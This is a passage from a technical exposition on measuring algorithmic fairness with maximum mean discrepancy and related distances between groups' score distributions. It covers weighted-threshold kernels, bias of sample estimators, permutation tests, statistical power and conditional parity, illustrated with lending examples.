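Forecasters use a closely related construction. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) studies a forecast score that integrates a squared difference between cumulative distribution functions, with extra weight on high-impact outcomes such as heavy rain. The paper proves that weighting the thresholds is equivalent to transforming the values and then weighting all thresholds equally. For model scores, the transformation is $v(s) = \int_0^s w(\tau)\,d\tau$, and the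 kernel is $\min(v(s), v(t))$.

The transformation shows what a given choice of weights leaves out. Suppose a lender expects its threshold to stay between 0.55 and 0.75, and spreads the weight evenly over that range. Then $v$ turns every score below 0.55 into 0 and every score above 0.75 into 1. In the eleven-person example, the scores of 0.4 and 0.5 both become 0, and the score of 0.9 becomes 1. MMD is 0.2, which is the threshold gap throughout the range. The gap of 0.8 at lower thresholds has no effect.

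A kernel from this family is characteristic when every interval of thresholds has some weight. If an interval has none, two groups' distributions can differ there and still have an MMD of zero. An MMD of zero under the lender's kernel therefore doesn't establish parity of the full distributions, but this doesn't matter if the threshold stays in the expected range.

It is also possible to combine a uniform weight with extra weight on the threshold $\tau_0$ that is currently in use:

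$$k(s,t) = \min(s,t) + c\; 1[s \ge \tau_0]\, 1[t \ge \tau_0].$$

Squared MMD is then the integrated squared gap plus $c$ times the squared gap at $\tau_0$, so the gap at $\tau_0$ cannot exceed $\mathrm{MMD}/\sqrt{c}$. This kernel is also characteristic. The extra term is hard to use in training, though, because a small change in a score doesn't affect it unless the score crosses $\tau_0$.

Gaussian kernels do not belong to this family, but their MMD also depends only on the gaps. Write $D(\tau) = R_A(\tau) - R_B(\tau)$ for the signed gap. For any kernel with continuous second derivatives, integration by parts gives

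$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 D(\tau)\, D(\tau')\, \frac{\partial^2 k}{\partial s\, \partial t}(\tau,\tau')\, d\tau\, d\tau'.$$

For the Gaussian kernel, the second derivative is positive when the two thresholds are less than $\sigma$ apart and negative when they are further apart. Gaps of the same sign therefore reinforce one another at nearby thresholds and partly offset one another at more distant ones. As a result, a Gaussian MMD is not an average of squared gaps and cannot be read directly in units of selection rates.

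### The witness function in terms of gaps

For the weighted-threshold kernel, the unscaled witness function at a score $u$ is

$$\int_0^u w(\tau)\, \big( R_A(\tau) - R_B(\tau) \big)\, d\tau.$$

The slope of the witness function at any score is group A's selection rate minus group B's when that score is the threshold, multiplied by the weight given to that threshold. The function therefore rises where group A's selection rate is higher and falls where group B's is higher.

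Rychener and colleagues propose interpreting test functions as utilities. With uniform weight, the test functions are those whose squared slope integrates to at most 1 over the score range. Some of them both rise and fall, as with the Gaussian kernel. But if one group's selection rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold, the witness function, with its sign chosen to favour that group, never falls, so it is a plausible utility for someone who wants a high score.

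In the four-person toy example, group B's selection rate is never lower than group A's. Group A scores 0.35 and 0.55, and group B scores 0.45 and 0.65. Group B's rate is higher by 0.5 for thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.65, and the rates are equal elsewhere. Squared MMD is the squared gap times the total length of the two intervals, or 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The witness function, taken as group B minus group A, rises over both intervals and is flat between them. In the eleven-person example, group B has the higher selection rate up to 0.5 and group A has the higher rate above it, so the witness function changes direction whichever group is subtracted from the other.

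### Yes/no outputs

If a model returns only 0 or 1, the choice of kernel hardly matters. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of the two groups that receive a 1. Group A's average feature vector is $p\,\varphi(1) + (1-p)\,\varphi(0)$, and group B's is the same with $q$ in place of $p$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $(p-q)\,(\varphi(1) - \varphi(0))$, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = (p-q)^2\, \big( k(1,1) + k(0,0) - 2k(0,1) \big).$$

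The second factor in the squared MMD is a constant that depends only on the kernel. It is 1 for the uniform-weight kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, it is almost exactly 2 with a bandwidth of 0.1 and 0.79 with a bandwidth of 1. The bank that approves 50 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B has a threshold gap of 0.15. Its MMD, computed on the decisions, is 0.15, 0.21 or 0.13 under these three kernels, which give the same information about the gap on different scales.

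When an auditor has only yes-or-no decisions, MMD depends only on the difference between the groups' selection rates. Computing it therefore adds no information, and the result is not in the familiar units of that difference. MMD also cannot replace the disparate impact ratio, which depends on the ratio of the rates. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that its Wasserstein fairness measure is likewise equivalent to the ordinary gap in rates when outcomes are yes or no. Distances between distributions can add information beyond the selection rates only when the output takes more than two values.

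### Two pairs of score distributions

Two simple cases show how far the integrated squared gap can depart from the gap at a single threshold, in either direction.

In pair A, everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, the model selects no one in the first group and everyone in the second, so the threshold gap is 1, the maximum. But the gap is zero at every threshold outside the interval from 0.49 to 0.51, so the integrated squared gap is 1² × 0.02 = 0.02. The three-term formula also gives 0.49 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.02.

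In pair B, half of one group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, while half of the other scores 0.4 and half scores 0.6.

| Thresholds | Group with 0.1 and 0.9 | Group with 0.4 and 0.6 | Threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups have a mean score of 0.5 and a selection rate of 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5, so an audit at that threshold would find perfect parity. If the lender later raised the threshold to 0.7, it would select half of one group and nobody from the other. The integrated squared gap is 0.5² × 0.6 = 0.15, more than seven times the value for pair A.

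Which pair is worse depends on how the scores are used. If the threshold is fixed at 0.5, pair A has the largest possible gap in selection rates and pair B has none. If the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1, pair A has a gap at only 2 percent of thresholds and pair B at 60 percent. If the score sets a price, pair A produces a difference of 0.02 for everybody, which few people would notice.

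### Why a small MMD can hide a large gap

Moving the two scores in pair A closer together can make the integrated squared gap arbitrarily small. With scores of 0.4999 and 0.5001, it is 0.0002, but the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is still 1. So without other information about the scores, no positive value of this MMD, however small, rules out a large gap at some threshold.

Changing to another continuous kernel doesn't help. As two scores approach each other, their similarity under a continuous kernel approaches the similarity of a score to itself, so MMD goes to zero. With the Gaussian kernel, the test functions have slope at most $1/\sigma$, so MMD is at most $1/\sigma$ times the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's.

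*Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for scores between 0 and 1 and a continuous characteristic kernel, MMD goes to zero if and only if the distributions converge weakly, which means that the averages of all continuous functions of the score converge. A selection rate is the average of a step function, which is not continuous, so it may not converge at a threshold where the limiting distribution has a cluster of people with exactly that score. It does converge at all other thresholds. The paper also notes that two nearby point masses never converge in total variation, however close they come, as in pair A.

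### A bound for smooth score distributions

A small MMD limits the largest gap in selection rates if scores cannot cluster too tightly. Suppose neither group's score density exceeds $L$. Then an interval of width $d$ contains at most a share $Ld$ of either group. Raising the threshold by $d$ therefore lowers each selection rate by between 0 and $Ld$, so the gap changes by at most $Ld$.

Let $g$ be the largest gap over all thresholds, and let it occur at $\tau^*$. At a distance $d$ from $\tau^*$, the gap is still at least $g - Ld$, so it stays above zero for a distance of at least $g/L$ on each side. The gap is zero at thresholds of 0 and 1, which means that both of these intervals lie inside the score range. For the uniform-weight kernel,

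$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \ge 2 \int_0^{g/L} (g - Lu)^2\, du = \frac{2g^3}{3L},$$

and solving for $g$ gives

$$g \le \left( \frac{3L \cdot \mathrm{MMD}^2}{2} \right)^{1/3}.$$

In practice the bound is rather weak because of the cube root. If $L = 3$, no interval of width 0.01 contains more than 3 percent of a group. An MMD of 0.032 (a squared MMD of 0.001) then guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.165 at every threshold. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 would require an MMD of 0.0053 or less.

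No better bound is possible under the same assumption, as an example shows. In both groups, 90 percent of people have the same smooth distribution of scores outside the interval from 0.45 to 0.55. The scores of the remaining 10 percent are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.55 in group A and between 0.45 and 0.50 in group B. The density in these intervals is 2, and the selection rates at a threshold of 0.5 differ by 0.1. Squared MMD is about 0.00033, and the bound with $L = 2$ gives exactly 0.1.

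If only one group has a bounded density, the argument works on only one side of $\tau^*$, and the bound becomes $(3L \cdot \mathrm{MMD}^2)^{1/3}$. Probability theorists have long used a similar result for the Wasserstein distance $W_1$. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives the largest gap as at most $\sqrt{2L\,W_1}$ when one distribution has a density of at most $L$. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) gives more general versions. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (2026) extends the comparison to several dimensions, also under an assumption about the density of one distribution.

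Many real scores have no density. A single decision tree gives the same score to everyone in the same leaf, and some lenders round scores to whole points. A different bound holds for rounded scores. If all scores are multiples of $h$, the gap is constant between neighbouring multiples, so the largest gap $g$ contributes at least $h g^2$ to the integral, and $g \le \mathrm{MMD}/\sqrt{h}$. For scores in whole percentage points, $h = 0.01$, so the largest gap is at most ten times the MMD.

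Anyone who has the individual scores can skip these bounds and calculate the largest gap directly. The bounds are useful when only an MMD is available, for example from a published evaluation, or when a developer wants to know what a low fairness penalty implies about decisions.

### Averages and maxima of the gap

The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap in selection rates that any threshold can produce. Rychener and colleagues treat it as the standard measure of approximate parity because, by the usual definition, a model is fair to within $\varepsilon$ when no threshold produces a gap above $\varepsilon$. In their experiments, they train with the energy distance and evaluate with the Kolmogorov distance.

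The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that one group's scores must move to match the other group's distribution. In pair B, the people at 0.1 move up to 0.4 and the people at 0.9 move down to 0.6. Each moves by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. Jiang and colleagues prove that the distance also equals the integral of the absolute gap in selection rates over all thresholds. Their proof also implies that the distance is the share of one group whose decision would change, at a randomly chosen threshold, if its scores moved to match the other group's. For example, someone whose score moves from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a different decision at every threshold in between, which is 30 percent of all thresholds.

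Han and colleagues call the same quantity the "area between cumulative curves" (ABCC), where the curves are the two groups' cumulative distribution functions. They also propose the area between the density curves (ABPC), which is twice the total variation distance and so ranges from 0 to 2. Half of the ABPC is the largest difference in selection rates that any rule based on the score could produce, including rules that select several separate bands of scores.

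The ABPC does not depend on how far apart the scores are. It is 2 whenever the groups have no scores in common, so it is 2 for both pair A and pair B. In a finite sample, few people may share exactly the same score, so Han and colleagues first smooth the scores into estimated densities. The result then depends on the amount of smoothing. With a Gaussian smoothing bandwidth of 0.1, the estimated ABPC for pair A falls from 2 to about 0.16.

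Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, object that an average can conceal a severe gap at particular thresholds. They compare two models trained on Adult, a dataset of US census records:

| Model | ABCC | Largest threshold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with FairMixup, an earlier fairness method | 0.066 | 0.240 |
| Trained with Jin and colleagues' method | 0.072 | 0.136 |

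The FairMixup model has a slightly smaller ABCC than the other model, even though its worst threshold gap is much larger. The MMD under the uniform-weight kernel is at least as large as the ABCC, and its square is at most the ABCC times the worst threshold gap. This MMD therefore lies between 0.066 and 0.126 for the FairMixup model and between 0.072 and 0.099 for the other. Because these ranges overlap, the ABCC and the worst gap do not determine which model has the smaller MMD.

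The largest gap has its own weakness, which is that a narrow cluster of scores can determine it. On the Bank dataset, which concerns a bank's marketing calls, Jin and colleagues found a largest gap of 0.118 that arose from a large number of predictions near 0.02. Their measure, maximal local disparity, reduces this sensitivity. For each threshold it takes the smallest gap within a distance $\varepsilon$, and then it takes the largest of these values:

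$$\max_{\tau}\; \min_{|u-\tau| \le \varepsilon} |R_A(u) - R_B(u)|.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the Kolmogorov distance. With a larger $\varepsilon$, a gap counts only if it persists over an interval of width $2\varepsilon$. If the densities are at most $L$, the smoothing lowers the result by at most $L\varepsilon$. Without a bound on the densities, it can remove a gap completely. In pair A, the measure drops from 1 to 0 once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.01, even if 0.5 is the threshold in use. Few lenders would set a threshold near 0.02, so the smoothing is reasonable in the Bank example, but $\varepsilon$ applies equally to thresholds that matter. Weights on thresholds can distinguish between the two.

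Here are all the measures for the two pairs, with uniform weight for MMD:

| Measure | How it treats threshold gaps | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold gap at 0.5 | Takes one threshold | 1 | 0 |
| Difference in means | Averages signed gaps | 0.02 | 0 |
| Wasserstein-1, or ABCC | Averages absolute gaps | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Squared MMD | Averages squared gaps | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| MMD | Root mean square gap | 0.14 | 0.39 |
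| Kolmogorov distance | Takes the largest gap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maximal local disparity, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | Takes the largest persistent gap | 0 | 0.5 |
| ABPC | Compares densities instead | 2 | 2 |

For scores between 0 and 1, the difference in means is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is at most the MMD, which is at most the Kolmogorov distance, which is at most half the ABPC. MMD lies between the average gap and the maximum gap because it squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight than they have in the Wasserstein distance. A gap over a very short interval still contributes little.

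The measures that take absolute values or squares do not show which group is ahead. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, address this by splitting the Wasserstein distance into a part from thresholds that favour one group and a part from thresholds that favour the other. In pair B, each part is 0.15. The integrated squared gap splits in the same way, into two parts of 0.075.

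### Whether rescaling the scores should matter

The effect of a uniform weight on thresholds depends on the scale of the scores. With logistic regression, a lender could set its threshold on either the weighted sum or the probability and make the same decisions. But giving equal weight to equal intervals of the weighted sum corresponds to a weight proportional to $1/(\tau(1-\tau))$ on the probability scale, so a probability threshold near 0.95 counts about five times as much as one near 0.5.

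In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) regard this dependence as a defect. They warn that a company could hide a disparity by stretching the parts of the scale where the gap is small and compressing the parts where it is large. For instance, if everyone in one group scores 0.1 and everyone in the other scores 0.9, the integrated squared gap is 0.8. Changing these scores to 0.49 and 0.51 preserves everyone's rank but reduces the integrated squared gap to 0.02.

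Weighting each threshold by how often that score occurs in the population keeps the average absolute gap in selection rates the same when scores are rescaled, as long as their order doesn't change. This is equivalent to picking people at random, using each person's score as the threshold, and averaging the absolute gaps. For example, if two equally large groups have no tied scores and everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other, the average is 0.5 before and after any such rescaling. Using the same weights in the MMD formula gives a kernel on ranks, $\min(F(s), F(t))$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the whole population. The squared MMD is then the two-sample Cramér–von Mises statistic, up to a factor that depends on the sample sizes.

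Han and colleagues also want a measure to be unaffected by rescaling. Their ABPC and the Kolmogorov distance meet this requirement, but their ABCC doesn't. Miroshnikov and colleagues argue for the opposite requirement, that the measured disparity should shrink to zero as the difference between the groups' outputs does. The Kolmogorov distance and the ABPC fail this requirement, because if everyone in one group receives one income and everyone in the other receives a slightly higher one, both measures stay at their maximum until the two incomes are equal.

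The disagreement is about how the output is used. A price or a salary is meaningful in itself, so a measure should reflect the distance between 0.49 and 0.51. A credit score that is only compared with a threshold has no natural scale, so the objection from Becker and colleagues is convincing in that case. Their weights still may not match the thresholds in use. An employer that interviews the top 2 percent of applicants cares about thresholds that receive only 2 percent of the weight, and if 90 percent of applicants come from one group, that group's scores largely determine the weights. When the likely thresholds are known, weighting them directly avoids both problems.

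## Estimating the distance and testing it on samples

So far the people in each example have been the whole population. An auditor usually has only a sample, such as one year's applicants, and wants to know how the model scores applicants in general. Two random samples from the same distribution almost never contain exactly the same scores. The MMD between two samples is therefore usually positive even at parity, and the auditor has to work out how much of it is due to chance.

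### Two estimators

Suppose the auditor has scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ from group A and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ from group B. The simplest estimate treats the samples as if they were the populations and puts sample averages into the three-term formula:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}_b^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,t_j).$$

This is the plug-in estimate. Its first two sums include each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1 with a Gaussian kernel. The population formula has no such pairs, because $S$ and $S'$ are the scores of two people drawn independently. Gretton and colleagues therefore also give an estimate that leaves them out:

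$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}_u^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i,t_j).$$

The second estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many samples equals the true squared MMD.

Suppose group A's scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, group B's are 0.4 and 0.6, and the kernel is Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.1$. Similarity is 0.607 for scores 0.1 apart, 0.135 for scores 0.2 apart, 0.011 for scores 0.3 apart and nearly zero for scores 0.4 apart. Group A has three pairs of different people, with similarities of 0.135, 0.135 and 0, which average 0.090. The plug-in estimate counts each of these pairs in both orders and adds three self-pairs, each with similarity 1, so its average is (3 + 2 × 0.271)/9 = 0.394.

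| | Plug-in | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within A | 0.394 | 0.090 |
| Average similarity within B | 0.568 | 0.135 |
| Average similarity between A and B | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Estimated squared MMD | 0.15 | −0.59 |

The unbiased estimate is negative because the two groups' scores alternate, so everyone's nearest neighbours belong to the other group. An estimate of a squared distance can be negative even though the squared distance itself cannot. At parity the true value is zero, and an estimate that averages zero over many samples must be negative in some of them to balance the positive ones. Rounding negative values up to zero would bring back an upward bias. Since a negative number has no real square root, reporting the squared estimate unchanged is simplest.

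### How large the bias is

Of the $m^2$ ordered pairs within group A, a share $1/m$ are self-pairs. With a Gaussian kernel, each has a similarity of 1 where an independent pair would have $E\,k(S,S')$ on average. The same happens in group B, so

$$E\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}_b^2 = \mathrm{MMD}^2 + \frac{1 - E\,k(S,S')}{m} + \frac{1 - E\,k(T,T')}{n}.$$

At parity the first term is zero and the two averages are equal, which leaves

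$$E\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}_b^2 = \Big(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\Big)\big(1 - E\,k(S,S')\big).$$

With groups of 50 and 5,000 and an average similarity of 0.5, this is 0.0202 × 0.5, or about 0.010. An auditor who takes the square root would report an MMD of about 0.10 between groups with identical score distributions. Almost all of this comes from the smaller group. With 5,000 people in both groups, the apparent MMD would be only 0.014. If an auditor ranks several minorities by their plug-in MMD from the majority, the smallest minority can rank first merely because it is small.

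For the uniform-weight kernel $\min(s,t)$, whose squared MMD is the integrated squared gap in selection rates, the bias is a sum of sampling variances. A selection rate measured on $m$ people has a variance of $R(1-R)/m$, where $R$ is the true rate. The squared gap between two measured rates therefore overstates the true squared gap, on average, by the sum of the two variances. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, groups of 50 and 5,000 show a root mean square gap of about 0.058 at parity. The unbiased estimate corrects this at each threshold. With $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ for the measured rates, it equals

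$$\int_0^1 \Big[ (\hat R_A - \hat R_B)^2 - \frac{\hat R_A(1-\hat R_A)}{m-1} - \frac{\hat R_B(1-\hat R_B)}{n-1} \Big] d\tau.$$

For the five scores above, the plug-in value with this kernel is 0.028 and the unbiased value is −0.067.

Other distances, including the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances, are also biased upward. According to a lemma by Rychener and colleagues, for any integral probability metric $D$ and any penalty $\rho(D)$, such as $\lambda D^2$, the average penalty on samples is at least as large as the penalty on the populations. At parity it is strictly larger if $\rho$ is strictly increasing and the model doesn't give everyone the same score. The lemma as printed allows any smooth, non-decreasing $\rho$, but away from parity $\rho$ must also be convex, as the square is. If $\rho$ levels off, random variation in the distance can lower the average penalty.

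Small batches make the bias severe. Suppose a developer computes the penalty on 64 people at a time, six of them from the minority. With the same average similarity of 0.5, the apparent MMD is 0.30 even at parity. The unbiased estimate removes this bias but needs at least two people from each group, so Rychener and colleagues keep adding people to a batch until it has two from each.

### A guaranteed margin of error

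Gretton and colleagues also bound the distance between the plug-in estimate and the true MMD. If the kernel's values lie between 0 and $K$, then for any two distributions and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$P\Big( \big|\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}_b - \mathrm{MMD}\big| > 2\big(\sqrt{K/m} + \sqrt{K/n}\big) + \varepsilon \Big) \le 2\exp\Big( \frac{-\varepsilon^2 mn}{2K(m+n)} \Big).$$

The square roots allow for the bias, and $\varepsilon$ allows for random variation. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of error that holds with at least 95 percent probability. For a Gaussian kernel, $K = 1$, and the margins are as follows:

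| Group sizes | Margin of error for MMD |
|---|---|
| 50 and 5,000 | 0.70 |
| 500 and 5,000 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.11 |
| 24,600 and 24,600 | 0.05 |

A Gaussian MMD cannot exceed 1.41, so an auditor can learn very little with a margin of 0.70. Collecting more data on the larger group hardly helps, because even with unlimited data on that group, the margin is still 0.67 when the smaller group has 50 members. The bound is this wide because it must hold for every possible pair of distributions. Gretton and colleagues describe the tests based on such bounds as conservative.

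### What the calculation costs

Both estimators compare every person with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of people. Groups of 50 and 5,000 form about 13 million pairs in total, which a computer can handle easily, but a million applicants form about 500 billion.

For large samples of equal size, Gretton and colleagues propose an estimate with linear cost. It works with a quantity computed from two members of each group:

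$$H_{ij} = k(s_i,s_j) + k(t_i,t_j) - k(s_i,t_j) - k(s_j,t_i).$$

Averaging this over all $i \ne j$ gives an unbiased estimate of squared MMD that is almost identical to the one above. The linear version averages $H_{12}$, $H_{34}$, $H_{56}$ and so on, using each person once. It is still unbiased but much noisier. Gretton and colleagues argue that the noise is acceptable when data are plentiful, because a test can reach a given error rate with less computation by using more people. An auditor with 50 people in the smaller group can't add more people to make up for the noise.

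As a compromise, a block estimate divides the sample into blocks of $B$ people per group, computes the unbiased estimate within each block and averages the results. This reduces the number of operations from about $m^2$ to $mB$.

With a single score per person, the energy distance needs no such approximation. A program sorts all the scores together, then updates the two selection rates at each score in turn. The difference between the rates is constant from one score to the next, so the program multiplies its square by the length of the interval and adds up the results. The total is the exact plug-in value for the uniform-weight kernel, which is half the energy distance. Sorting $N$ people's scores takes time roughly proportional to $N \log N$, and well under a second for a million scores. The same method works for any weighting of the thresholds.

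### The permutation test

A permutation test asks whether the observed distance is larger than chance would produce if the groups had the same distribution. It has these steps:

1. Compute the squared MMD between the two groups.
2. Pool all $m+n$ scores and remove the group labels.
3. Pick $m$ of the scores at random, label them group A, label the rest group B, and compute the squared MMD again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 999.
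5. Count how many of the shuffled values are at least as large as the observed one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value. At the 5 percent level, the test rejects parity if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

If the distributions are identical, the real labels are one of many equally likely ways to label the pooled scores. The test therefore wrongly rejects parity at most 5 percent of the time, for any kernel and any group sizes, as long as the people are independent of one another and the auditor didn't use the labels to choose the kernel. The bias of the plug-in estimate doesn't invalidate the test, because the shuffled values have it too. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the kernel values, so the program computes them only once.

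The five scores above can be labelled in ten ways, one for each choice of the two people in group B. With the uniform-weight kernel, the actual labelling has the smallest squared MMD of the ten, so the p-value is 1. If group B had the two highest scores instead, the squared MMD would be 0.18, the largest possible. Giving group B the two lowest scores produces the same value, so the p-value would be 2/10. The test therefore could not reject at the 5 percent level however these five scores were divided between the groups.

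For groups of 50 and 5,000, the permutation test is much more sensitive than the bound. In large samples at parity, the squared plug-in estimate behaves like a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which exceeds 3.84 times its mean at most 5 percent of the time. The mean here is 0.010, so the test rejects parity once the estimated MMD reaches a threshold of at most about 0.20. A test based on the bound would need an estimate of 0.70.

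With several groups, the auditor also has to allow for the number of tests. Five age bands make ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 0.5 percent level keeps the overall risk of a false rejection below 5 percent. Each pair then needs at least 199 shuffles, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.005.

### Power

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects parity when the distributions really differ. Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, set out an approximation for the test with $m$ people in each group:

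$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left( \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2 - c_\alpha/m}{\sqrt{V_m}} \right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $V_m$ is the variance of the unbiased estimate, and $c_\alpha/m$ is the critical value, above which the test rejects. The constant $c_\alpha$ depends on the kernel and the distributions but not on $m$. As the sample grows, the critical value and the variance both shrink towards zero while the true squared MMD stays the same, so the power of a test with a characteristic kernel approaches 1 for any difference, however small.

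For the bank with approval rates of 50 and 35 percent, squared MMD on the decisions is 0.0225 with the uniform-weight kernel, and $c_\alpha$ is about 1.39 at the 5 percent level. With 100 people in each group, the critical value is 0.0139 and $\sqrt{V_m}$ is 0.0218, which gives a power of 65 percent. The power is 21 percent with 20 people per group and above 99 percent with 1,000. The formula is only a guide in small samples. A more direct calculation, possible here because the outputs are yes or no, gives a power of 57 percent for groups of 100.

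Since the dependence on $m$ is known, an auditor can estimate the other quantities on a pilot sample and then work out how many people a full audit needs. Deka and Sutherland mention using a sample of 32 to roughly estimate the power with 2,000 people. They also warn against dropping the critical value from the formula, which earlier work on choosing kernels did. Without it, the formula never gives a power below one half, so weak tests look better than they are.

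The block estimate leads to a simpler test. With $b$ blocks, it is an average of $b$ independent estimates, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, and the auditor needs no permutations. Let $V_B$ be the variance of the estimate from one block, which the auditor can calculate from the spread of the block results. At the 5 percent level the test rejects parity when $\sqrt{b}$ times the average exceeds $1.645\sqrt{V_B}$, and its power is approximately

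$$\Phi\left( \frac{\sqrt{b}\;\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_B}} - 1.645 \right).$$

Suppose the bank has 400 decisions per group. By these formulas, the full test has a power of 97 percent, while a test with 20 blocks of 20 people per group has 54 percent. The block test evaluates only a twentieth as many pairs, but it loses so much power that Deka and Sutherland use the full test for their main results. Block tests are especially unsuitable for small groups, because fifty people make only five blocks of ten, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

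### Significance and the size of the difference

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that rates sensitive photos of men at 73 percent and of women at 73.5 percent. The paper says an ordinary two-sample test would label the model unfair, although most people would see no significant discrimination. The test's result would, however, depend on the number of photos. If the figures are shares of photos, the test would need about 60,000 photos of each sex for an even chance of rejecting parity. It would almost certainly not reject parity with a few hundred of each, and almost certainly would with a million.

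Fu and colleagues therefore replace the hypothesis that the distance is zero with the hypothesis that it is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They first normalise squared MMD so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{4K - \lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_B\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2$ is the average similarity within group A. In the toy example of eleven people, this is 0.71/(4 − 0.68 − 1) = 0.31. The test rejects when the estimate exceeds $\varepsilon$ by more than a margin for sampling error. Their application is counterfactual fairness, which compares a model's outputs with its outputs after a change to the sensitive attribute, but the same idea works for two groups of people.

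Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult. Fu and colleagues note that people may accept a difference of 5 percent in pass rates in one recruitment setting but not in another. Their normalised distance makes the choice harder because it doesn't translate directly into pass rates. An auditor who uses a weighted-threshold kernel can instead state the tolerance as a root mean square gap in selection rates.

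Failing to reject is not evidence of fairness, even when the test includes a tolerance, because a small sample makes rejection less likely, just as it does in the ordinary test. If 10 of 20 people in each group get a loan, the observed gap is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −0.31 to 0.31. To show that a difference is small, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses and reject the claim that it is larger than $\varepsilon$, which requires a confidence interval that lies entirely below the tolerance.

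When MMD is clearly above zero, the normal approximation behind the power formula gives such an interval. Suppose the bank has 1,000 decisions per group and the unbiased estimate of squared MMD is 0.0225. The 95 percent interval is then about 0.010 to 0.035, which corresponds to an MMD between 0.10 and 0.19. This would be evidence that the distance is below 0.20 but not that it is below 0.15. The approximation fails near zero because the estimate is no longer normally distributed. Gretton and colleagues' bound still holds there but gives a wide interval.

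Group sizes are often very uneven when auditors combine attributes, for example to look at older women from one ethnic minority. The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* found that in small groups, standard fairness metrics often flag violations that are essentially noise, while in large groups, fixed tolerances miss real disparities. It proposes a Wald test (an estimate divided by its standard error) for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also calculates the smallest disparity the test could detect at each group size. An auditor can publish this figure next to a non-significant result so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for parity.

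Repeated audits make a false rejection more likely. A lender that tests its model on new applicants every month at the 5 percent level has a 46 percent chance of at least one false rejection in a year, even if the model satisfies parity throughout. Sequential tests avoid this increase by using stricter critical values from the start.

### Testing parity among comparable people

Demographic parity compares whole groups, but a company may argue that a difference between them reflects some legitimate factor. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, study conditional parity, which allows for this. It requires the outputs to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same value of a chosen factor. It becomes equalized odds when that factor is the true outcome.

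Neither kind of parity implies the other. Ritov and colleagues cite Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, which accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Adjusting for department showed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to more competitive departments. The result of a conditional test therefore depends on the factor it conditions on. If that factor is a close proxy for the protected attribute, as a zip code can be for race, the test permits the discrimination it should detect.

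Their kernel test works like a partial correlation. It predicts the kernel features of the output and of the protected attribute from the chosen factor, then measures how strongly the prediction errors vary together. With suitable kernels, the population value of this measure is zero exactly when conditional parity holds. The measure resembles HSIC, except that it first removes the influence of the factor. The protected attribute can be continuous.

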